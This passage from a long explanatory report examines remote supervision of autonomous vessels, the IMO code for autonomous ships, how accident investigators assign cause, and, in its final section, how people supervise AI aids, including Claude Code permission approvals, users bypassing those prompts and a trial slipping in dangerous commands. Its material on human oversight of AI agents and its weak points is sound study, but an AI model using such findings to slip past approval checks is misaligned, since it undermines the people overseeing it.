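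The NTSB found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient for an area that recreational boats often used. Schuler (2026) explains in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the craft could not assess or avoid traffic without help. As a result, neither the pilot nor the craft could keep a proper lookout. The motorboat was not broadcasting its position by Automatic Identification System (AIS), so with the cameras off, the pilot probably had no sign of its approach, however closely he watched the screen.

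Turning on the cameras might not have been enough. At 20 knots, the motorboat covered half a nautical mile in 90 seconds. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the craft had no horn and that the motorboat's operator was not monitoring his radio. So the pilot would have had to notice the motorboat and drive the craft out of its way. The motorboat's operator had little chance of seeing the craft, because only about a foot of its hull showed above the water and the waves were three feet high.

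The NTSB's six recommendations are therefore more about making such craft visible than about supervising them. One is that NOAA should match its remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, mode and location. This is sensible, because a craft holding position in an empty sea needs much less supervision than one doing so on a route used by fast boats.

A similar craft sank off England a year later. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. Iceni Legend, 22.4 metres long with six people on board, was taking personnel to a wind turbine. X18, 4.58 metres long, was conducting an underwater survey. The collision holed Iceni Legend's port bow, but the vessel returned to port without help and nobody was hurt. X18 remains on the seabed.

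MAIB's interim report of September 2026 gives these facts but no causes. It records clear skies, a low sun, a half-metre swell and a 10-knot wind. The investigators have considered visibility and communication between the two vessels, and which rules apply to uncrewed craft. By September they had finished investigating but still had to send out a draft report for 30 days of consultation. MAIB does not appear to have published the final report by early December 2026. The interim report does not describe what X18's operator could see or was doing, so it would be premature to call this another failure of remote supervision.

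### Remote supervision in the simulator

Experimenters can vary the supervisor's task, which accident investigators cannot do. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated vessels. Each participant first faced a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then a takeover, in which they had to detect the event and take control themselves.

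| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

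The time limits are realistic for a late takeover. At 13 knots, a ship covers about 130 metres in 20 seconds and 400 metres in 60. Aratere's night master took 31 seconds to notice the unexpected turn, so a 20-second limit would have passed before he gave an order.

A centre may still need navigators despite the finding about gamers. The study tested short interventions, and a seafarer's experience may matter more in planning a voyage, judging what another ship will do or recognising that a sensor is wrong. The finding about boredom does little to weaken the earlier research on vigilance, because thirty minutes is an eighth of a four-hour watch and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

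The sample of 32 participants was small for a study with five factors. With two conditions each, the factors make 32 combinations, so a design that covered all of them would have had one participant in each. Such a study can compare 16 people who supervised one vessel with 16 who supervised three, but it gives much weaker evidence on whether, for instance, decision support makes up for having three vessels. The takeover always came second, so practice or tiredness could also explain part of any difference between it and the handover.

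#### When two vessels need help at once

The step from one vessel to three matters commercially, because an operator who can supervise only one vessel saves little labour. Suppose each vessel needs the operator once every ten hours on average, at unpredictable times, and each intervention takes ten minutes. While the operator is helping one vessel, the chance that a particular other vessel will need help is about 1 in 60. The chance that at least one of the others will need help is:

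with three vessels: 1 − (59/60)² ≈ 3%

with ten vessels: 1 − (59/60)⁹ ≈ 14%

A fleet of ten vessels also needs more interventions in total than a fleet of three. Two vessels would need help at the same time about once every seven hours in a fleet of ten, compared with about once every 100 hours in a fleet of three, which is about 14 times as often.

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation is optimistic because it treats each vessel's problems as independent. Fog or interference with satellite signals could affect several vessels in the same area at once. A centre should therefore plan for its worst hour and have a second operator who can take over some of the vessels.

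### How much an AI system should explain

An officer who receives only a suggested turn has to work out whether it makes sense. Researchers call a system transparent if it also shows the reasoning behind its advice. For example, the system might identify the ship the turn is meant to avoid and show where both ships will be in ten minutes.

More explanation is not always better, because an officer might understand the traffic better after reading it but take too long to act. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 trained navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They set out to measure how transparency affects situation awareness, mental workload and task performance. Measuring all three is important because transparency may improve one and worsen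 another.

The levels of situation awareness are perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested separate layers of explanation in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but adding layers did not improve awareness equally at every level. The researchers also saw a tendency toward passive decision-making.

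This result is awkward for designers because the explanations that people like best may also make it easier to accept advice without checking it. Passive acceptance does no harm when the advice is good, so a study would have to include some bad advice to find out whether officers with explanations reject it more often than officers without them. That would measure supervision better than asking whether officers like the display.

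An explanation also cannot reveal an error in the data behind it. The mock-up that Madsen and colleagues tested earlier showed approaching ships as AIS symbols. If a ship broadcasts a false position, the system can give a clear and consistent explanation for a manoeuvre to avoid it, even though the ship is somewhere else. The officer still has to check the symbol against the radar, and a display could help by showing whether radar, a camera or only AIS supports each detection.

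Most participants in these studies of advice knew the job. The earlier study by Madsen and colleagues also used navigators, but only seven, which is enough to find confusing features and collect suggestions but too few to estimate how often officers would accept a bad manoeuvre.

Simulator sessions are also too short to show what officers do after months of good advice. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, treat trust as something that changes during supervision. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce the roughly three years of good service that Royal Majesty's officers had from their GPS receiver before it failed.

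### Do AI lookouts reduce risk?

An electronic lookout does not get tired and can watch in all directions at once, so it could plausibly catch ships that a bored or sleeping officer misses. The figures that vendors cite do not establish how often it would. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, reports several of their claims:

- **Anschütz** tested an automatic collision avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and said that all its functions "performed excellently".
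- **Robosys Automation** compared routes chosen by its VOYAGER AI system with routes chosen by people, using the Australian Maritime College's simulators. Its chief strategy officer said the AI system's choices were "in the middle of the pack", while people showed the more extreme behaviour.

Both are the companies' own accounts. The Anschütz figure is a number of scenarios, not a detection rate or a comparison with an officer. The Robosys trial included people, and avoiding extreme choices may be valuable, but a typical choice is not necessarily a safe one. The officers on Polesie and Verity both accepted passing distances far below those courts have suggested, so a system that imitated them would have looked normal.

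ABB, which also develops electronic lookouts, is more cautious. Kalevi Tervo, who manages its work on autonomous ships, told Laursen that besides reporting objects, human lookouts perform undocumented tasks and use their initiative. He expects an electronic lookout to be most useful when little is changing, as in good weather on the open sea, and suggests that the bridge could sometimes be unattended in those conditions.

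That is a reasonable place to start, since people monitor worst during those hours. But it depends on the system recognising when conditions have changed and on an officer reaching the bridge in time. If the system detects a ship six miles away and the two are closing at 30 knots, the officer has 12 minutes to get there and understand the situation. If it first detects a small boat at half a mile, the officer has one minute at the same closing speed.

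#### How a better average can hide a worse result

An AI lookout may also change how carefully the officer watches. Suppose an attentive officer detects 90% of objects in time, but only 50% when relying on an AI lookout. The AI lookout detects 95% of large ships but 40% of low-lying craft such as the one on Lake Erie. If the officer and the system miss objects independently, their combined detection rates are:

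| Object | Attentive officer alone | Attentive officer with AI | Less attentive officer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship | 90% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Low-lying craft | 90% | 94% | 70% |

In an invented example where 95% of encounters are with large ships, a less attentive officer with AI detects about 96% of all objects, compared with 90% for an attentive officer alone. But the officer with AI misses three times as many low-lying craft as the attentive officer. The example ignores that a real officer would find low-lying craft harder to see than ships, but it shows why a single detection rate is not enough to judge the system.

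#### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair trial would compare three bridge teams: an officer with a human lookout, an officer with an AI lookout, and an officer with both. The rules already require a human lookout at night, so comparing the AI lookout with an officer alone at night would overstate the AI's benefit. The teams should face the same traffic, including vessels that do not broadcast AIS, in daylight, darkness, fog and glare.

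The trial should mainly measure how far away each team detects a danger, how often it misses one, and whether the officer turns in time. It should also count false alerts per hour and record whether officers with AI make fewer checks of their own. It should last long enough for the officers to get used to the system, and someone other than the vendor should choose the scenarios and publish all the results.

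Serious collisions are too rare for a trial to show quickly whether an AI lookout prevents them. Suppose a ship has one every 1,000 years of service on average, and an AI lookout halves that rate. In a trial with 100 ships in each group, the expected number of collisions would be 0.1 a year without AI and 0.05 with it, so in any given year both groups would probably have none. Close passes and late turns happen often enough to compare, although nobody can be sure that fewer close passes mean proportionally fewer collisions.

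### IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted its first safety code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree independently of people, including under remote control. The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), requires human oversight to be part of the design rather than left for the operator to arrange later.

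#### Masters and remote operators

Every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, however much of its operation is autonomous. The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The autonomous system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked that it is correct and approved it.

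Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that the international seafarers' training code requires for the same duties, plus training in remote operation. Good simulator results would not substitute for these qualifications. Operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control.

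Several provisions address failures that investigators have found on crewed ships.

| Provision in the code | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate | On Aratere, a 2-degree limit blocked the crew's attempts to take control |
| Only one location should have control at a time, and both ship and centre should show which | On John S. McCain, nobody noticed that another station had the steering |
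| The master should approve every change to the voyage plan | On Muros, the master never saw the revised route |

Under the last provision, a master ashore who approves plans for several ships could sign them as a formality, as some masters do at sea.

The code's chapters on staffing and remote operation do not set a maximum number of ships per operator, and "ample time" is not defined in seconds. Each ship needs its own document stating the staff it requires, and the government that approves the document may have to review the arrangements if a centre adds a second ship. This flexibility makes sense while the technology is changing, but it means governments must decide how many ships are too many for one operator, with little experimental evidence. Under the code, an abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, and operators should be able to pass the alerts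 for selected ships to another workstation.

A ship that can no longer operate within its limits, for example because it has lost its link to shore, should enter a "fallback state" that is planned in advance and suited to the ship's location. Stopping may be safe in open water, but the craft on Lake Erie was already holding its position when the motorboat hit it.

#### Legal status in late 2026

The code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is "non-mandatory", according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it, and a shipowner has to comply only if a government makes it a condition of approval or puts it into national law. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* points out that autonomous ships must still follow the existing mandatory conventions. The code gives them no privileges over other ships.

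IMO's Maritime Safety Committee was due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a period of gathering experience with the code, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code covers cargo ships subject to the main international safety convention. It only invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, which would include X18. It does not apply to ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service, such as NOAA's research craft. The US Coast Guard has been drafting its own policies on uncrewed vessels since 2020, and had not published them when the NTSB reported on the Lake Erie collision in October 2026.

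It is less certain whether the code covers an AI lookout on a crewed bridge. Under the code, a ship counts as autonomous only if its technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do to conduct or control the ship's functions; more automation alone is not enough. A system that replaces the human lookout could fit that description, while one that only adds symbols to a chart might not. The code applies only if the ship's government considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, so two governments could treat the same equipment differently.

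## How investigators assign cause and how much their reports prove

IMO's code for autonomous ships includes remedies for failures that investigators found on crewed ships. Whether these are the right remedies depends on how well the investigators identified the causes. Investigators often have good evidence of what happened in the last few minutes before an accident. They have more difficulty deciding which of several earlier mistakes to call the cause, and the most difficulty working out how much a practice raises the risk on other ships.

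### Three explanations for the same kind of accident

#### Officers did not follow sound rules

The collision regulations do not depend on any particular equipment. An officer who must give way has to notice the other ship and make an early, obvious turn, and officers do this every day with ordinary radars and autopilots. If a crew had the time and room to comply but did not, new equipment or rules may achieve little.

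The collision between Polesie and Verity fits this explanation well. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) found "significant shortcomings" in how both officers applied the regulations, but no reason to change the regulations. Neither officer had a lookout, although it was dark. The chief inspector, Andrew Moll, called the loss "wholly avoidable" in MAIB's *Polesie/Verity report published* (2026). The UK regulator, the MCA (2025), also linked several recent collisions and groundings to poor lookout and watchkeeping.

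But MAIB noted that small ships in this area often turn late and accept close passes. If many officers break a rule in the same way, investigators still have to explain how the habit developed and why nobody corrected it.

A broken rule is also not necessarily a cause of an accident. Alnic MC, the tanker that collided with the destroyer John S. McCain, had fewer people on the bridge than its company required. According to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the NTSB thought extra people were unlikely to have changed the outcome.

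#### The equipment invited the error

A navy can discipline or replace a sailor, but the next one will use the same controls. If one small slip can make the helmsman lose control of the steering, someone will probably make it eventually. The NTSB found that the design of John S. McCain's touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors" that led to the collision. It asked the Navy to apply ASTM F1166, a standard for designing ship equipment around its users, when modernising such systems.

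Other crews had the problem too. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens because accidental taps could move the rudder.

However, destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident, and a Navy spokesman denied that it had played a major role in this one. That earlier record is weak evidence that the design was safe, because the published accounts do not record how often crews rearranged the controls in backup manual mode close to other ships. The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor but does not mention the touch screens.

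#### The organisation failed to train and check

Several experienced people on Aratere tried to take control from the autopilot, but nobody had given them a procedure for it, and none of them knew how the new system worked. In TAIC's *Ferry grounding reveals risks when safety-critical upgrades overlook operational impacts*, the chief investigator, Louise Cook, named the management of change as the key issue.

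Interislander's procedure for identifying the risks of a change excluded like-for-like replacements, so staff could have followed it without comparing the old and new steering systems. The company also required annual assessments of bridge practice. TAIC found no evidence of recent assessments that met this requirement, although assessors had praised a different Aratere crew in December 2023.

This explanation fits almost any accident, since someone ashore could always have done more training or auditing. It is useful only if it identifies a specific measure that would have changed what the crew did. It also does not explain why an accident happened when it did. Aratere had sailed for three weeks with the same gap in training before a late button press exposed it.

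#### One report can support all three

TAIC found that Aratere's crew had not fully followed the bridge procedures, that the steering system gave no clear feedback when a transfer failed, and that the company had managed the upgrade badly. It also used standard terms to describe how likely various measures were to have changed the outcome.

| Measure | What TAIC thought it would have achieved | Probability |
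|---|---|---|
| Following the bridge procedures, including a thorough briefing | The crew would have avoided the turn or detected it earlier | Very likely (over 90%) |
| Training on how to transfer control | The crew would have corrected the turn before the grounding | Very likely (over 90%) |
| A manual written for this ship | The crew would have learned how the new system differed | Very likely (over 90%) |
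| One manager responsible for the whole project | The ship would not have grounded | Likely (over 66%) |

Several measures could each have prevented the same grounding, so these probabilities need not add up to 100% and are not shares of the blame. The figures are expert judgements, because nobody has measured how often ships run aground on similar departures after a thorough briefing.

When an accident has several causes, an official body has some choice about which to emphasise. In its account of the John S. McCain collision, the US Navy stressed that the captain disregarded three officers' advice to bring extra crew to their stations in time. The NTSB put the Navy's own inadequate oversight of the ship first among the causes.

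Official bodies can also disagree about whether something was a cause. Singapore's investigators listed insufficient action by the tanker's crew as a contributing factor, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The NTSB did not list this as a cause.

An experiment could help separate the three explanations. Researchers could put sailors who had never served on John S. McCain into a simulator, train half of them to transfer control, and give half of each group a display that shows more prominently who has the steering. If most of the untrained sailors failed with the original display but managed with the better one, that would suggest the equipment was at fault. If trained sailors managed with either display, better training would have been enough. If nearly everyone managed, the conduct of the particular crew would be a more plausible explanation. The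 tests after the Ovit, Muros and Aratere groundings showed how the equipment behaved, but not how other officers would have used it.

### Do "complacency" and "over-reliance" explain anything?

A Navy spokesman attributed the John S. McCain collision to human error made worse by "complacency, indifference, non-compliance, overconfidence" and disregard for watchkeeping requirements. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB's probable cause included the officers' "overreliance" on automation, poor training, and poor design.

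Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into something measurable. For example, an investigator might write that an officer did not check the GPS because he was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that he did not check it. No observation could disprove this explanation, and it would fit almost any accident in which someone missed something. "Over-reliance" also implies a correct amount of reliance, which the writer rarely specifies.

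In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued for using "complacency" more narrowly, to mean monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires and, as a result, missing a failure or reacting late. It appeared mainly when other tasks competed for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it.

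Eye tracking can measure attention separately from the error. In one experiment in the review, air traffic controllers used an automated aid that failed to warn of a conflict between two aircraft. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it. At least in the laboratory, then, complacency can be identified without the circularity of inferring it from the error. The result also makes "complacent" a poor criticism, because the word describes something competent people do when they are busy.

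A standard for monitoring is harder to set at sea. Suppose checking a reliable GPS receiver every half hour is reasonable. An officer who does so can still miss a failure that causes harm within 20 minutes, and it would be wrong to call that officer complacent. Looking more often may not help if the officer overlooks the warning each time, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the Royal Majesty grounding from the crew's perspective. They argued that automation changes people's work instead of just taking over part of it, and that it creates new ways to make errors and delays both their consequences and the chance to detect them. An officer who misplots a bearing near land may discover the mistake at the next fix, but the error on Royal Majesty lasted for more than a day.

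This account does not need a flaw in the officers' character to explain how the error could last so long. But a reconstruction from the crew's point of view can make almost any decision look reasonable, and this one explains less well why the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

Evidence from ordinary voyages could test these explanations. If complacency is a lasting trait, the same officers should neglect checks across many systems and voyages. If it comes from divided attention, most officers should check less when they have more to do. If the display is the cause, different crews should miss the same small warning and notice a larger one. The display cannot be the whole explanation, because the ferry Marco Polo's crew misunderstood a GPS failure after ten minutes of repeated alarms.

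### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

People judge the same decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of medical cases. The researchers had prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

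Accident investigators always know the outcome of the decisions they judge. The captain of John S. McCain did not call extra crew to the bridge because he wanted them to have another hour of rest, Miller and colleagues reported. Two months earlier, the destroyer Fitzgerald had been in a fatal collision, and word had spread that some of its sailors had been working 100-hour weeks. The Navy later faulted the captain's decision, but the NTSB recommended applying international rest standards to naval crews. If the captain had woken his sailors early and a tired one had made the mistake, investigators might have criticised him for that.

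The captain may still have been wrong. His officers had advised him before the accident to call the extra crew, so the criticism does not depend only on hindsight. Advice, warnings and standing orders from before an accident are a fairer basis for judging a decision than its outcome.

Even with hindsight, experts can disagree about what would have worked. In its review of the Verity collision, the German vessel traffic service (VTS) authority concluded that Polesie could have avoided Verity with a last-second turn to starboard. MAIB's reconstruction indicated that if Polesie had continued turning to port, the ships would have missed each other by more than 0.04 nautical miles, or about 75 metres. That is less than half Polesie's length, and MAIB had to work out part of Verity's movement from its Automatic Identification System (AIS) track, so its estimate of the gap is less certain than its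 conclusion that the VTS intervened too late.

### Missing witnesses and recordings

Polesie's voyage data recorder showed MAIB when the officer selected Verity on the radar. Verity had no recorder, so MAIB could not establish how its officer was using his equipment. The crew of a ship with good recordings may appear to have made more mistakes only because investigators can see more of what they did.

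The German authorities gave MAIB only selected voice recordings from the VTS. German law lets witnesses refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and MAIB acknowledged that key witnesses might have been following legal advice. Isle of Man law, which applied to Verity, requires people to answer an inspector truthfully, so the island's ship registry does not allow anyone to use the report in court to assign blame. MAIB wants IMO to require recorders on cargo ships of 500 to 3,000 gross tonnage on international voyages. That would help with missing recordings, but a recorder cannot show why an officer made a decision.

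### Why "the alarm was off" does not give the risk

Suppose investigators examine ten groundings and find that the depth alarm was off in eight of them. This sounds like strong evidence that switching off the alarm is dangerous. Now suppose that the ten groundings happened in the course of 10,000 voyages:

| | Ran aground | Did not run aground |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm off | 8 | 7,992 |
| Alarm on | 2 | 1,998 |

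The risk of grounding is 0.1% whether the alarm is off (8 in 8,000 voyages) or on (2 in 2,000). The alarm was off in most of the groundings only because it was off on most voyages.

If crews had switched off the alarm on only 2,000 of the 10,000 voyages, the risk would be 8 in 2,000 (0.4%) with it off and 2 in 8,000 (0.025%) with it on. The risk would then be 16 times as high with the alarm off. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases, because investigators do not normally examine the voyages in the right-hand column.

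The British and Danish interviews revealed disabled alarms and what DMAIB called "inappropriate" safety settings among ordinary users, but they do not show the share of voyages on which alarms were off.

Researchers would not need to examine all 10,000 voyages. They could compare the ten groundings with, say, 100 safe voyages by similar ships through the same waters, using voyage data recorders or electronic chart display (ECDIS) logs to find out whether the alarm was on. If it was off on 20 of the 100 safe voyages, the odds ratio would be:

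(8 ÷ 2) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 16

For rare events such as groundings, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. If the alarm had been off on 80 of the safe voyages, the odds ratio would be 1, meaning the risk of grounding was the same with the alarm on or off.

Even a high ratio would not prove that silencing the alarm caused the groundings. Crews who silence alarms might also be more tired, or sail more often in narrow channels where alarms are a nuisance. Researchers would have to compare ships with similar crews and routes. Reconstructions of individual accidents can show whether a working alarm would have sounded in time, as MAIB's did for Kaami.

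Evidence from sources other than accidents is also starting to accumulate. The marine insurer NorthStandard has drawn on more than 5,000 assessments of ECDIS knowledge since early 2024, according to the UK Hydrographic Office (2026). Such tests can show what officers misunderstand, but not whether they leave the alarms on during a night watch.

### Accident totals and the benefit of ECDIS

Official totals give some sense of how common accidents are. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA)'s *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) counts 26,751 cases that EU member states reported between 2015 and 2024, an average of 2,675 a year. There were 2,659 in 2024, down 50 from 2023.

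More recent figures show no consistent trend. SAFETY4SEA's *UK MAIB annual data 2025* gives MAIB's totals as 1,586 occurrences in 2023, 1,510 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. According to Shipping Telegraph, the insurer Allianz Commercial reported in its 2026 review that shipping incidents worldwide fell by about 16%, to 2,818. The three organisations cover different ships and periods, so their totals are not directly comparable.

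These figures are counts, so they don't show the risk per voyage. If the number of accidents stays the same while the number of voyages rises by 10%, the risk per voyage falls by about 9%. Most of the cases also have little to do with supervising automation. In MAIB's 2025 figures, the most common kinds were damage to or loss of equipment (376) and accidents to people (222), compared with 67 collisions.

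Accident reports also leave out the groundings that automation prevents. Fjæreide, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)*, tried to estimate these for the classification society DNV. They built a Bayesian network, which links events such as an officer's workload and the detection of a danger by conditional probabilities, and used it to compare ships with and without ECDIS on three routes. In the model, ECDIS reduced groundings by about 36%.

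| Ship and route | Modelled groundings per ship per year | Recorded average worldwide | Financial benefit of ECDIS per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large oil tanker, Kuwait to Marseille | 0.070 | 0.0064 | $396,000 |
| Small product tanker, Norway to Stockholm | 0.12 | 0.0064 | $175,000 |
| Bulk carrier, Australia to Tokyo | 0.032 | 0.016 | $295,000 |

Fitting ECDIS and training the crew cost an estimated $75,000 per ship, so the system paid for itself in all three cases. Almost all the benefit came from avoiding damage and oil spills. Few groundings kill anyone, and if saving lives were the only benefit counted, ECDIS would have cost at least $14 million per life saved.

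The 36% effect was modelled, not measured. It applies only when a ship is already on a dangerous course, so it leaves out any effect ECDIS has on how often officers plan a dangerous route, as they did on Ovit and Muros. The model also assumes full electronic chart coverage and trained officers who use the system. Ovit's officers could not use their ECDIS effectively, so the benefit on such a ship would probably be smaller.

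The modelled grounding rates are two to nearly 20 times as high as the recorded averages. Fjæreide and colleagues said the rates differ because the model describes particular routes and because many minor groundings go unreported. If many do go unreported, even the number of groundings is uncertain.

*Worldwide and Routespecific Coverage of Electronic Navigational Charts* reports that similar assessments found ECDIS cost-effective for passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers and gas carriers. These assessments are not all independent, because the DNV team adapted its model from the passenger ship study. The effect of ECDIS would also be hard to isolate by comparing accident rates before and after it became compulsory, because the rules took effect in stages during the 2010s, when watch alarms were also becoming compulsory.

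### Conclusions that survive these limits

Findings about equipment are the most secure because engineers can repeat the tests. Kongsberg reproduced the steering transfer problem on Aratere after it recurred in 2025. Investigators don't need an accident rate to conclude that this problem could keep a crew from taking control.

One accident is also enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After Royal Majesty, no designer could safely assume that a position alarm would detect every loss of GPS. The case does not show how often such alarms fail, but even a rare failure may be worth fixing if it can wreck a ship and the fix is cheap.

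Patterns that recur across ships, crews and manufacturers are harder to dismiss as one crew's bad habits. The interviews and the silent or badly set alarms on several unrelated ships are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how much it raises the risk.

A claim that some action would have prevented an accident is more convincing when the action would have left a wide margin. An early turn by Polesie or Verity would have left minutes to spare, while the outcome of the last-second turns depended on a few dozen metres. Accident reports cannot establish what share of groundings complacency causes, or whether automation has made ships safer overall.

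## Which failures recur when people supervise AI decision aids

Researchers can give people wrong AI advice on purpose and count how many accept it. These experiments, and records from AI tools in daily use, help show which failures on ships' bridges also occur elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and software development, and it is much stronger for some failures than for others.

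### Approval without examination

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI tool for writing and running code on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve individual commands. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

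Anthropic studied how people respond to a dangerous command by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

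The company had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was announcing an automated check to replace it. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a deleted file would do them no harm. Programmers may be more careful with their own work, but even if they refused three times as often as the testers, they would still approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

How carefully people review an AI's work seems to depend on what they have to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some may reject a plan because they want something different, but with a rejection rate this high, users are evidently reading the plans.

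Doctors also accept wrong advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (an AI system that generates text). For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

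Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each.

The advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial does not show whether the misled doctors didn't check the advice or checked it and found it convincing. It also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided baseline.

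*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a trial with pathologists, adopting a wrong AI diagnosis caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low partly because the AI model was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 cases were among those, as seems likely, a wrong AI diagnosis caused harm one time in ten.

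The maritime pattern therefore also occurs with AI decision aids, although its frequency varies widely. It is clearest when people approve many small actions while doing other work, and it seems weaker when experts examine each case as their main task.

### Warnings ignored because most are false

Breast screening in Germany can be used to test whether people ignore alerts that are usually wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared screening with and without AI support among almost 462,000 women at 12 sites. Radiologists using the AI system first read the images themselves. If they judged an examination normal but the system rated it highly suspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

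The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The share of alerts that led to a diagnosis was:

204 ÷ 2,233 ≈ 9%

The radiologists evidently did not treat the alerts as a nuisance. They accepted almost half of them, although about nine in ten did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. They also spent a median of 99 seconds on the highly suspicious examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those the system had not classified.

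One likely reason is that the alerts, at about one for every 117 examinations, were much rarer than alarms on a busy bridge. Each alert also pointed to a particular place in an image the radiologist had just looked at. However, radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each examination, so those who found the alerts useful may have seen more of them.

Permission requests from coding tools are more like bridge alarms, because they are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions, and users respond to them much as ships' officers respond to alarms. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed.

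This pattern partly applies to AI decision aids. The German results suggest that people will investigate alerts even when most are false, if the alerts are rare and specific. A better test would vary the number of false alerts while keeping the task the same.

### Checks that share the system's error

Some AI systems cite sources so that users can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how well this works in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches medical documents and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources.

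Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and these ratings were closely related to whether they changed their minds.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong | Adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Adopted it in 17 of 50 cases (34%) |
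| CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) |

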